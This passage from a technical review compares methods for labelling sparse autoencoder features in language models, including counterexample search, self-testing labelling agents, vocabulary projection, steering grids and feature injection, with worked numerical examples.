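The sample is also small. Even if the first 50 features can be treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the overall failure rate is about 26% to 52%. All 50 come from one late layer of one model. Paulo and colleagues found that features in later layers have more explainable effects on the output, so labels for an earlier layer might miss fewer output-side roles.

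### Finding text that proves a label wrong

Delphi's explainer never receives text on which the feature is inactive. EleutherAI illustrates the risk with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, but both fit many of the activating passages. A passage about a bus stop, where the feature is inactive, would rule out the broad label, and one containing "won't stop" would rule out the narrow one.

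Randomly chosen text on which a feature is inactive rarely provides the first kind of evidence. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the corpus, so a random passage will seldom contain the relevant word, and even a label that is far too broad will correctly exclude the passage. Inactive examples have to closely resemble active ones to be useful, as the experiment with pairs of similar images in the previous section also suggested.

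Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, build their method on such close contrasts, searching for sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. If a label fits one of these sentences, it is too broad. In the invented example above, "the late king" might be enough to show that the label "the word 'late'" is wrong.

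Ma and colleagues also change the label's form and how the explainer produces it. The label has separate components, so it can express more than one meaning, and a tree-based procedure is used to revise it over several rounds. They report that both changes improved the labels, and that testing against close contrasts exposed biases in existing methods.

The same approach can test claims about more abstract features. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't. The paper argues that this may select features for verbal cues that often accompany reasoning, because the sparsity penalty favours stable patterns over the more varied content of the reasoning itself. It proposes inserting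 tokens into text and using a language model to help find counterexamples. For example, a feature that became active when "therefore" was added to a recipe would be a poor candidate for a reasoning feature.

### Agents that test their own labels

SAGE, the agent built by Han and colleagues, writes its own test sentences. It starts from the ten strongest passages on Neuronpedia and proceeds as follows:

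1. The explainer proposes several labels, including at least one claim about what should not activate the feature.
2. For each label, a language model writes a short sentence that the label predicts will activate the feature.
3. The program runs the original model on the sentence and measures the feature's activation.
4. A language model compares the result with the prediction. It accepts the label if the activation is strong, and revises it if the match is only partial. If the result contradicts the label, it tries a different sentence, and it rejects the label after repeated failures.
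5. A final review looks for gaps in the evidence and can request more tests, for up to three rounds. SAGE then combines the accepted labels into one description, which may list several meanings.

One Gemma-2-2B feature had a Neuronpedia label about synchronisation in multithreaded programs, especially locks. SAGE confirmed that the feature was active on locking code in Python, C++ and Java. It then tested "He turned the lock on the door", found no activation, and added to the description that the feature excludes ordinary uses of "lock". The original label was correct, but readers could not tell from it what the feature excludes.

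Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in each of three models. GPT-5 wrote the labels for both methods, so neither had a stronger explainer. In one test, a language model wrote new sentences from each label, and a sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the best corpus example. SAGE did better in all 12 combinations of model and layer, with an average success rate of 59%, compared with 30% for Neuronpedia. In the other test, a model used the label to predict the activation of each token in new passages. The average correlation with the true activations was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia.

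The second result is probably the better guide to how much the labels improved. SAGE repeatedly writes sentences and keeps the labels whose sentences activate the feature, so it in effect selects labels that do well on the first test. Even on that test, its success rate was only 28% in the last of the four layers tested in Qwen3-4B.

SAGE also uses far more tokens, about 26,500 per turn, while EleutherAI's 2024 pipeline used a prompt of under 1,000 tokens for each label. SAGE's descriptions can be hard to read. The one for the "can't" feature includes the phrases "orthography/punctuation/newline robust" and "occasional spillover", which would probably not have met Parkhamchuk and Payne's standard of readability.

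*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar agent that tests each label on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not. The agent then revises the label based on the weakest results. One feature's first label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting and didn't mention informal French. The revised labels all described the feature as responding to informal French.

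Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures partly reflect the number of candidates, because each original label was ranked against up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The French example is better evidence that revision can correct a serious mistake, though it doesn't show how often.

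SAGE accepts or rejects a label based on when the feature is active, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent leaves its optional steering test out of the ranking by default. Both could correct a label that is false or too broad, but they wouldn't reliably catch the seven labels in the audit that left out a feature's effect on the model's output.

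## Measuring what a feature does to the output

There are three ways to directly measure a feature's effect on the output. Vocabulary projection takes the least compute because it doesn't run the model. Token change runs the model on a few passages with the feature clamped and records how the logits change. Steered generation clamps the feature while the model writes new text.

### Vocabulary projection

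Gur-Arieh and colleagues compute the projection as

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v),

where v is the feature's decoder direction, W_U is the output matrix and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before that matrix. The result w has one score for every token in the vocabulary.

This example uses the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the toy SAE and an invented vocabulary of four tokens. A simple form of the rescaling divides this vector by the root mean square of its entries, here 0.577, which gives (1.04, 1.39, 0).

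| Token | Row of W_U | Score |
|---|---|---|
| cute | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.21 |
| lovely | (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) | 1.04 |
| tax | (0.4, −0.3, 0.8) | 0.00 |
| fierce | (0, −0.5, 1) | −0.69 |

The feature promotes "cute" and "lovely", suppresses "fierce" and has no effect on "tax". With a real vocabulary, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and had GPT-4o mini describe their common theme. They also tried replacing the decoder direction with the encoder direction, and the output matrix with the input embedding matrix. The formula's combination of decoder direction and output matrix generally gave the best descriptions.

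The method requires little computation because a single matrix multiplication covers a whole dictionary of features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that covering all the features in the MLP layers (the blocks of neurons) of Gemma-2-2B takes about 140 times less computation this way than scanning 3.2 million tokens for activating examples.

Projection gives only correlational evidence, because it ignores the layers between the feature and the output. Suppose that a later layer in the toy model adds (0, −1, 0.5) for each unit of the feature. The total change is then (0.6, −0.2, 0.5). If we ignore the rescaling, this raises "tax" by 0.70 and "fierce" by 0.60, but "cute" by only 0.20, so the projection would have listed the wrong tokens. A feature in an early layer has more layers after it that could change its effect in this way, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that projection described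 steered text worst in early layers and improved with depth.

Projection also fails for features that no token expresses. A feature that tracks how far the model is into a passage corresponds to no particular word, but its list will still have a top 50 tokens, and an explainer may well find a theme in them.

### Projecting onto other parts of the model

A feature's direction can also have effects outside the output matrix. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses three further projections, which also need no text. The first multiplies the feature's encoder row by the input embeddings to find which input tokens should activate it. The other two concern attention, which moves information between token positions in a transformer. Each position produces a query, and the model compares it with the keys of earlier positions to determine where to take information from.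 The two projections multiply the decoder direction by the next layer's query and key matrices to find whether the feature changes where a position takes information from or how much attention it receives.

The input projection helps explain the trouble with early layers. Liu and Deng counted a feature as token-coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features passed this test in the early layers under the output projection, but more than half passed in the final layer. Under the input projection, the pass rate was high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. An early-layer Llama feature may therefore have a clear meaning on the input side even if the list of tokens it promotes is uninformative.

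Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the two projections give similar results. In both, the pass rate was high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle. On average, about a quarter of Gemma features passed the test under the output projection. Liu and Deng set their thresholds at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Looser thresholds raised the share to about half and stricter ones lowered it to a tenth, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same. The spelling requirement is also demanding, and the tourism feature that promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" would probably fail it.

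Liu and Deng then tested the projections causally by setting one token-coherent feature to zero on the passage that activated it most and measuring the change in the logit of its top projected token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across 16 layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama. Removing a feature of similar size that had failed the coherence test, at the same position, changed that token's logit by at most 0.13. This comparison is biased towards the token-coherent feature, since the token came from its own list, but removing that feature also changed the model's whole output distribution much more. So for token-coherent features, the projection usually identifies a token that the feature affects. The tests on Llama began at layer 16, so they don't cover the early layers, where the output projection finds almost nothing.

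The attention projections identified features that strongly affect where the next layer attends. Removing one of these features changed the relevant attention more than removing a matched feature did, by a median factor of at least 43 for queries and 9 for keys. Such a feature may be important without promoting any particular word, in which case a list of tokens would describe it poorly. The attention projections show which parts of the model use the feature but not what it means, so they don't provide a better description.

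### Token change

Token change replaces the calculation with a measurement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 32 random passages of 32 tokens each from the Pile and ran the model on them twice, once normally and once with the feature clamped to a high value. For each token t in the vocabulary, they computed

Δ(t) = average of (logit of t with the feature clamped − logit of t without)

over all 1,024 positions. The 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most went to the explainer.

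This evidence is causal because the two runs differ only in the feature. Both runs include the later layers, so the method would have found "tax" in the toy example. But it measures the effect of setting the feature to a high value on random text, where the feature may never be that active. The feature that promotes the concept of war in passages about business might do something different in a recipe, and an average over random passages would hide the difference.

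Vocabulary projection and token change often agree. For one feature in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, vocabulary projection suggested days, weeks and weekends, and token change suggested weeks and weekends along with some programming terms. The feature's label, written from activating text, was about political events and milestones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw this agreement between the two methods often enough to leave token change out of their manual comparison of descriptions.

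Their estimate puts the compute for token change below that for projection, but the figure corresponds to only about 8,000 tokens in total. Each feature needs its own clamped run, which is 1,024 tokens at their settings, so about 3,100 features would use as many tokens as the corpus scan of 3.2 million. Token change therefore takes little compute only when there are few features to explain, not a whole dictionary.

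### Reviving dead features

Both methods work on features that have no activating examples, which matters because up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs were dead in Neuronpedia's data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead features and tried to activate them. For each one, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the output-side descriptions, and a program built another 1,450 prompts by combining tokens from the top and bottom of the feature's lists. They counted a feature as revived if any prompt activated it.

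The prompts revived 491 of the residual-stream features (62%) and 85 of the MLP features (9.1%). These percentages imply groups of about 790 and 930 features, although the paper describes an equal split of 1,850. Of the revived features, 73% activated on a two-token prompt made up of the beginning-of-text marker and one token from the lists, while only 12% activated on one of Gemini's sentences.

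A two-token activation proves that the feature can activate, so it seemed "dead" only because nothing in the corpus sample activated it. The activation is much weaker evidence of what the feature detects, because each feature had about 1,600 chances and any activation counted. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report how many features the same number of random tokens would have activated, so it is unclear how much the output-side lists helped. The lists also included suppressed tokens, and a feature that activates on a word it suppresses needs a different description from one that activates on a word it promotes.

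The token's frequency also matters. If the token is a common word, it must have appeared many times in Neuronpedia's scan without activating the feature, so the activation probably depends on the token's unusual position at the start of a text. If the token is a rare fragment or a foreign word, the scan may have missed it, and the feature could be an ordinary detector of that token. Placing the token in a few normal sentences would help distinguish the two cases.

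One revived feature, in layer 23, has better support because its projected tokens, activating text and steered text all relate to games. Its projected tokens were all about games and players, and it activated on a phrase about player agency and branching narratives. When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about game tutorials, new versions of games and a night of bowling. However, they chose this feature as a clear example.

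### Steered generation

Steered text is often easier to interpret than a list of tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had the model continue three short openings, "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:", for up to 25 tokens while they clamped the feature at every position. This takes more work than token change, because the model produces the text one token at a time, someone has to find suitable clamping strengths first, and a person or another model has to read the results. Researchers also score labels by having a judge model match them to such texts.

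Choosing the steering strength is the hardest part. It must be high enough to change the text but not so high that the text becomes incoherent. A value that works in one model may be useless in another, because activations differ in size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that the average length of the residual stream at the steered layers was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. An added vector of length 10 is therefore substantial relative to Llama's activations but negligible relative to Qwen's.

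Gur-Arieh and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the effect instead of the strength. They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(t) · ln(p(t) / q(t)),

where p(t) is the probability of token t as the next token with steering and q(t) is its probability without. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the unsteered model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, steering that changes this to 84% and 16% has a divergence of about 0.25, and a change to 95% and 5% has one of about 0.5. The researchers looked for clamping values whose average divergence over the three openings was 0.25 or 0.5. They used one positive and one negative value for each target, which gave 12 texts per feature.

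One feature was labelled as urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions. Its positive values produced sentences about a contagious new epidemic, a public health emergency and an invasion of worms in a barn. Its negative values produced text about films, software instructions and prices, with no obvious theme. This is unsurprising, since epidemics have no natural opposite.

Higher targets damaged the text. At a divergence of 1, a feature for buying and downloading products made the model repeat "purchase" until it reached the length limit. A trial on 800 features with targets of 0.5 and 1 gave similar results overall but more broken text, so the researchers kept the lower targets. Their method controls only the first token after each opening, so the text can still break down later.

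Like token change, steering gives causal evidence, but a successful result doesn't establish what the feature represents. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) points out that if amplifying a feature makes a model reconsider its reasoning, the feature might detect uncertainty or might just make the word "Wait" more likely. The paper also re-examines 25 features that another group's method had selected for defending a model against disguised harmful requests. Of these, 21 activated almost exclusively on the first token of a prompt. Steering with those 21 raised the rate of successful defence from 51% to 91%, while steering with the four that responded to content had no benefit. Steering with a random direction of the same length raised the rate to 63%. Someone who had only the steering result for the selected features could easily have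 concluded that they recognised harmful intent.

### The steering grid

Researchers often check a label by steering its feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this as one cell of a grid. The columns are different strengths, and the rows are a single feature, several features together, and a random direction. They applied the grid to features that are active when small chat models answer questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?"

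One Gemma-2-2B feature was labeled as "AI self-disclaimer" and comparison with humans. The table shows the results of steering with this feature at five strengths, with 36 completions at each. Diversity is the ratio of distinct words to total words, relative to unsteered text.

| Strength | Contains an AI disclaimer | Speaks mainly as "we" | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 0.36 |
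| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0.98 |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 1.00 |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0.89 |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 0.51 |

At −200 the model wrote fluently in a collective voice, with phrases like "our ability to generate human-like text". A reader would not expect this from the label. They would expect suppressing the feature to reduce disclaimers, but most completions at −200 still had one.

Amplifying a Qwen feature with a similar label should have produced more disclaimers, but at a steering strength of +500 their frequency fell from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. Only 12 of the 96 completions at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. Unlike the earlier, less surprising result, this one therefore comes mostly from damaged text.

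The original label may also have been poor. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had Claude relabel the Qwen feature from its strongest examples, the new labels described introspective reflection and didn't mention disclaimers. Labels written from the steered text described a contemplative framing applied to any topic. The strongest examples were answers to introspective questions, so they couldn't show that the same framing would appear in a recipe. A search of 50 Qwen features found no other coherent change of voice, and the study doesn't estimate how common such changes are.

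The second row of the grid covers features that affect the output in combination. Three Qwen features had labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of 500 did not disrupt unrelated tasks. Suppressing all three at that strength turned a soup recipe into "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", which kept the layout of a recipe but had invented codes in place of some of the content.

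The sum of three directions also changes the residual stream more than one direction does at the same strength. The sum was 1.91 times as long as a single direction, so a fair comparison uses one feature at a strength of about 1,000. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made that comparison and added two controls that changed the residual stream by a similar amount.

| What the researchers steered | Strength | Completions with placeholder codes |
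|---|---|---|
| The three features together | −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone | −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions | −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five sets of three unrelated features | −500 | 0 of 360 |

The random directions show that the size of the push can't explain the codes, and the unrelated sets show that suppressing three arbitrary features isn't enough to produce them. The evidence that the three features matter together but not individually is weaker, because there were only seven cases, four of them from one recipe prompt, and the confidence intervals for the first two rows overlap slightly. In Llama, suppressing a single feature with matching force damaged unrelated text about as much as suppressing all three did, so the larger push accounted for most of the joint effect.

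The controls also damaged the output. The random directions reduced diversity to 0.65 of normal, and all five unrelated sets caused more obvious repetition than the original three features. The three features in Qwen therefore differ from the controls in the kind of damage they cause, not the amount. A random direction is a useful comparison for steering results, but it may also affect the model.

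### Checking that steered text is coherent

These results depend on being able to tell a new voice from broken text, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that two common automatic checks do this badly. The first looks for loops and very short outputs, and their version flagged any completion that had fewer than 20 characters, repeated a word six times in a row or repeated a character 21 times. When they amplified the three Qwen features together at +500, this check flagged none of the completions on unrelated tasks, even though diversity had fallen to 35% of normal. Every completion was highly repetitive, but the model was repeating whole phrases, which the rules don't cover.

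The second check tries to detect broken text by measuring how hard the steered text is for the unsteered model to predict, using average negative log-likelihood per token. It can miss broken text made of recycled phrases, which are easy to predict, and wrongly flag a real change of voice. The contemplative text from Qwen scored 6.8 times as high as normal output. Another feature made the model produce strings like "I, as, have, no, personal, feelings", which scored only 1.3 times as high. A filter that rejected everything above twice the normal level would have kept these strings and discarded the contemplative text.

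Word diversity caught both the recycled phrases and the strings of separate words, but it can miss failures that the loop check flags. With one of the unrelated sets of features, diversity was 1.17 times normal, while the loop check flagged 54% of completions. Using both checks would catch more failures than either alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had no human ratings to calibrate their thresholds against, so it is still worth reading a sample of the text at each strength before drawing conclusions.

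## Injecting a feature and asking the model what it means

Steering changes a model's output, but a person or another model still has to interpret the change. With injection, the model under study does the interpreting. A researcher writes a prompt asking what a word means, puts the feature's direction in the word's place, and treats the model's answer as a description of the feature. This needs no corpus, so it works even for a dead feature. But the model answers just as fluently when the direction has had no useful effect, so the main difficulty is telling good answers from bad ones.

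### From hidden states to features

Two groups published the basic technique in early 2024. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used a language model's ability to summarise a message in its prompt. They replaced the message with a hidden state, the residual stream vector at one token and one layer. Their prompt contained five copies of a placeholder token, followed by the start of a reply introducing a summary. At layer 3 they overwrote the vector at each placeholder with the hidden state, then let LLaMA-2-70B-Chat finish the reply.

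In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) described a more general version. The researcher takes a vector from one run of a model and inserts it into a run on a second prompt, choosing the prompt, the token position, the layer and the model, which can be a larger one. The researcher can also transform the vector before inserting it. Vocabulary projection is a special case in which the vector goes straight to the last layer. In one experiment, they took the vector for the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers and had the model describe it. The descriptions went from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander.

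Kharlapenko and colleagues applied the technique to SAE features and called it self-explanation:

1. The prompt contains a question about the meaning of the word "X" and the beginning of an answer, which stops just after the opening quotation mark of the definition.
2. At layer 2, the program replaces the residual stream at each "X" with the feature's decoder direction multiplied by a scale.
3. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model completes the definition.
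4. The program repeats this at other scales. In their main test, Kharlapenko and colleagues used 32 scales from 0 to 200.

A hidden state computed from real text has a natural length. A decoder direction is only one component of such a state, and its length is usually fixed at 1, so the researcher has to choose a scale. The direction would also rarely, if ever, occur alone at a token position.

### What the early layers have to read

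Kharlapenko and colleagues took features from layers as late as layer 12 of the 18 in Gemma 2B, but injected them at layer 2. The method therefore assumes that early layers can process a direction from a later layer as if it were an ordinary word.

All layers read from and add to the same residual stream, so Chen and colleagues hypothesise that the layers share one representation. They tested their method on synthetic stories from text-based games. Given only the hidden state for an object, the model had to choose between two descriptions of the object's state. It was right in about 60% to 80% of cases, similar to a linear classifier trained on 100 examples, and did better with hidden states from later layers.

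More recent results for untrained injection are less encouraging. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) measured how much of a short passage Llama-3.1-8B could recover from the hidden state at the passage's last token. On a scale from 0 to 1, Patchscopes scored 0.03 and SelfIE 0.12, while explainers trained for the task scored above 0.4 when the same model did the decoding. This was a harder test than explaining a feature, because a hidden state for a whole passage contains much more than one SAE direction. Still, the low scores show that untrained injection cannot always read a vector from the shared residual stream.

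The assumption is probably safest for features that represent a word or concept. A feature that mainly prepares the output, for example by making a closing bracket more likely, may have no meaning that early layers can use. But Kharlapenko and colleagues reported sensible descriptions of some abstract features, including one for repeated words and one for opposites. A commenter on their post tried the "opposites" feature and got references to the People's Republic of China, but suspected a mismatch between models.

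The injection layer also affects what other information is available to the model. By layer 2, other tokens in the prompt may already have picked up information about the original "X". The same reader noticed that at high scales the explanations drifted towards letters of the alphabet. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* that injecting at the embedding layer avoids this, because no layer then processes the original placeholder. The direction is then even further from the layer where the SAE found it, but Kharlapenko and colleagues report that this works as well.

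### Why the scale decides the answer

The model gives contradictory definitions when the scale is too low, and uninformative ones when it is too high, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The useful range differs from feature to feature and is often narrow.

Pepper and colleagues give an example of a feature from a Llama model that is active on code that handles events, such as a function that runs when a user clicks a button. They had a language model write short texts to fit each definition and counted how many activated the feature.

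| Scale | Untrained model's definition | Texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small hill or mound of earth | 0% |
| 2 | A device or system that detects and reports an event, such as an alarm | 17% |
| 3 | A formal meeting or announcement | 3% |

The definition at scale 2 is partly right, but nothing in the wording of the three answers shows that it is the best one.

This sensitivity may arise because each layer adds its own output to the injected vector. These additions soon outweigh a short vector but barely change a very long one, which keeps the model from processing it as it would a word. The right scale therefore depends on the size of the model's activations, as it does in steering. Another reader of the self-explanation post suggested matching the average length of the other token vectors in the prompt, which would at least give a starting point.

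### Self-similarity and entropy

Reading 32 definitions for every feature would take too long, so Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for measurements that could pick out the best scale. The first is self-similarity,

self-similarity(s) = cos(h(s), d),

where d is the decoder direction and h(s) is the residual stream at layer 16, at the last token of the prompt, after injection at scale s. The model is about to write the definition at this point, so if it has picked up the feature, some trace of the direction should be present there. Self-similarity can't choose the scale alone, because it keeps rising after the definitions have become generic.

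The second measurement is the entropy of the first token of the definition,

entropy(s) = −Σ p(t) ln p(t),

where p(t) is the probability that the definition begins with token t. If one token has a 90% chance and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33. If each has a 50% chance, it is 0.69. Entropy tends to rise at high scales, where the model loses the feature's meaning. It often has a local minimum at scales between 30 and 50, which frequently coincides with the best definition. But the overall minimum is usually at a lower scale, and sometimes at zero. At zero the prompt contains nothing of the feature, so the model can be confident about a definition that has nothing to do with it.

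Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore normalised the two measurements to comparable ranges and took their weighted difference:

composite(s) = α · self-similarity(s) − (1 − α) · entropy(s).

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, not the steering scale. This invented example uses α = 0.5:

| Scale | Self-similarity (normalised) | Entropy (normalised) | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 |
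| 40 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 |
| 150 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 |

The middle scale has the best combined score, although 150 scores best on self-similarity alone and 10 scores best on entropy alone. With these numbers, the middle scale stays best for any α between 0.25 and about 0.67, so the weight doesn't have to be exact. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not tune it extensively.

They kept the three scales with the highest composite scores, which is safer than keeping one, but the composite can still miss a good definition. In a manual check of 100 features whose self-explanations had seemed to disagree with Neuronpedia's labels, 5 had a correct definition outside the top three, or 10 under a stricter standard of correctness.

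To choose a scale, Pepper and colleagues generated one definition at each of six scales, scored each definition by how often texts written to fit it activated the feature, and kept the best. They then scored the winner again on new texts, because the highest of six noisy scores is likely to be too high. This method takes more computation than the composite and requires the SAE's encoder to check for activation. It also can't distinguish between definitions of a dead feature if none of the texts activates it. For other features, it is a more direct test than the composite, since a definition can have high self-similarity and low entropy and still be wrong.

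### The "Char" feature and the repeat prompt

Even at a good scale, self-explanation tends to capture what a feature means but miss how its words are spelled. Feature 14054 in Kharlapenko and colleagues' study activates only on words that start with "Char". When prompted for the feature's meaning, the model sometimes wrote definitions that seem to come from particular "Char" words, such as a gift (charity) or something pleasant (charming). A reader couldn't tell from these definitions that the feature detects four letters, though a dashboard would make it obvious.

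The "compile" feature showed a milder form of the same problem. Its self-explanations gave the word's broader meaning, so a reader would still need the examples to learn which word activates the feature most.

Kharlapenko and colleagues partly fixed this with a second prompt. It contains an instruction to repeat "X" four times exactly as written, followed by the start of a reply with the first three repetitions filled in. The program injects the direction at every "X", and the model generates the fourth repetition. The model therefore produces a token instead of a definition, and this partly recovered the spelling of the "Char" feature. The two prompts bring out different information, so it makes sense to run both. The repeat prompt usually has slightly higher self-similarity, but its curve across scales is often similar, so it won't help with a feature that failed because self-similarity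 was low.

The reader who noticed the drift towards letters tried a different fix. They cut the prompt to little more than the placeholder and replaced "X" with the tokenizer's marker for unknown text. They reported that the answers then contained the exact token for the "Char" feature about 80% of the time, but the definitions were still mostly invented. One described "char" as a quantity of something, and another as a sheet of felt.

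The reader's most successful version added activating examples. They took five to ten passages from Neuronpedia, replaced the activating word in each with the placeholder, and injected the direction there. The model then named "compile" at every scale from 10 to 100. It might have guessed the word from the passages alone, so running the same prompt with a random direction as a control would show how much the injection contributed. This version failed on a feature for pairs of names, which the shorter prompt had described better.

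### Detecting failed explanations

Kharlapenko and colleagues detect failures mainly by checking the highest self-similarity a feature reaches at any scale. If this maximum is low, the model probably hasn't picked up the direction, so they discard the explanation. A value above roughly 0.01 generally indicated success, but typical values differed between layers, so each layer needs its own threshold.

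The test gives both false positives and false negatives. It wrongly flagged a layer-12 feature for references from "the first" to "the second", although both prompts captured some of its meaning. It also failed to flag a feature for "Sara" and "trace", which had high self-similarity even though neither prompt explained it correctly.

A threshold of 0.01 is also very low. Gemma 2B's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. Comparing a feature's peak with its value at scale zero would probably be more informative than a fixed cutoff.

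Failures of the repeat prompt are easier to notice than failed definitions, which read like any other definition. When the repeat prompt fails, the model outputs a blank or the word "repeat" at most scales, probably copying the word from the instruction, and unrelated tokens at the few others. This makes the repeat prompt a useful check even for features whose spelling doesn't matter.

### How the prompt biases the answer

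The model can also answer wrongly by falling back on what it would have written without the injection. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, tested this with hidden states whose content they knew. They ran a model on a sentence about purple broccoli, took the vectors for "broccoli" and injected them into a question asking whether the colour of "x" was green or purple. The model answered "green", the usual colour of broccoli.

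They repeated the test on four models with many nouns and colours. Each sentence gave the noun its second most common colour. The models were on average 18.8% less likely to report that colour for nouns whose usual colour they already strongly preferred. For these nouns, they gave the colour from the sentence only 23% to 48% of the time, while a random choice between the two options would have been right half the time.

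Gong and colleagues' correction, called BALOR, also runs the question with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of the injected vectors. This shows what the model would answer from its general associations. BALOR then combines the two sets of logits:

corrected logit = (1 + β) · logit with injection − β · logit without,

where β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that "green" gets a logit of 3 and "purple" 2 with the injection, and that they get 4 and 1 without it. The uncorrected answer is "green". With β = 1, "green" gets 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 and "purple" gets 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so the answer becomes "purple".

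With the more stable of BALOR's two versions, the models reported the sentence's colour in 49% to 73% of cases. But the correct answer in this test was always the less usual colour, so any correction away from the usual answer would have improved the score, even if the injected vectors contained little information about colour. Sentences about green broccoli would be a useful control, since a good correction should leave those answers unchanged.

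BALOR doesn't transfer directly to SAE features because they have no ordinary word to put in the second prompt. Kharlapenko and colleagues had tried a similar correction, using an average word embedding as the neutral input. It didn't significantly improve the explanations, and at guidance strengths above 2 it made them worse.

Their prompt also has a different bias, because asking what a word means makes a dictionary definition likely whatever the feature represents. The wrong answers about hills and formal meetings have that form. The reader who shortened the prompt also found that replacing "word" with "concept" or "number" slightly changed the explanations at high scales. An answer that depends on such a change is weak evidence about the feature.

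Chen and colleagues proposed a way to find which parts of an answer come from the injected vector. For each token in the answer, they subtract its probability without the injection from its probability with the injection, keeping the preceding tokens the same. Suppose the answer is that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction. If "Everest" is likely only with the injection, but "tourist attraction" is just as likely without it once the model has written "Mount Everest", then only the name can be attributed to the vector. The same calculation would work for SAE features, and it needs no neutral word.

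### Steering an image model with a blank picture

A vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, and a language model, which uses those vectors to answer questions about the picture. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used this structure to explain SAE features in the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. They gave the encoder a plain white image, added one feature's decoder direction at every position, and prompted the language model to describe the picture. Black images and random noise gave similar results.

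This version avoids one problem of the text method because the direction enters at the layer where the SAE found it. The later layers of the encoder process it as usual, and the language model is already trained to read the encoder's output. The scale still matters, but Ferrando and colleagues set it using 500 validation features instead of searching for the best scale for each feature. Directions from other features and random vectors of the same length gave much worse descriptions, so the prompt alone can't explain the results.

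The study compared steering with descriptions written from the five images that most activated each feature. It also tested a hybrid, in which the language model receives those five images while the encoder receives the feature's direction. One version of the images masks every part where the feature is inactive, and the other uses a heatmap to show where it is active.

The table gives two scores for each method. The ranking score is the probability that an image generated from the description activates the feature more than a random ImageNet image does, so 0.5 is chance. The overlap score compares the region that fits the description with the region where the feature is active, and is 1 for a perfect match.

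| Evidence for the description | Gemma 3 ranking | InternVL3 ranking | Gemma 3 overlap | InternVL3 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 | 0.211 | 0.220 |
| Top images, masked | 0.723 | 0.768 | 0.211 | 0.224 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| Hybrid, masked | 0.788 | 0.823 | 0.216 | 0.228 |
| Hybrid with heatmaps | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.203 | 0.203 |

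Steering alone had the lowest ranking scores but was competitive on overlap. The hybrid scored higher than the top images alone in every column, and its gains were much larger in ranking than in overlap. Both methods used the same images, so the gain comes from adding the direction. This is better evidence for combining injection with examples than the reader's experiment with "compile", although it comes from image models. However, the hybrid needs a collection of images that activate the feature, which injection alone does not.

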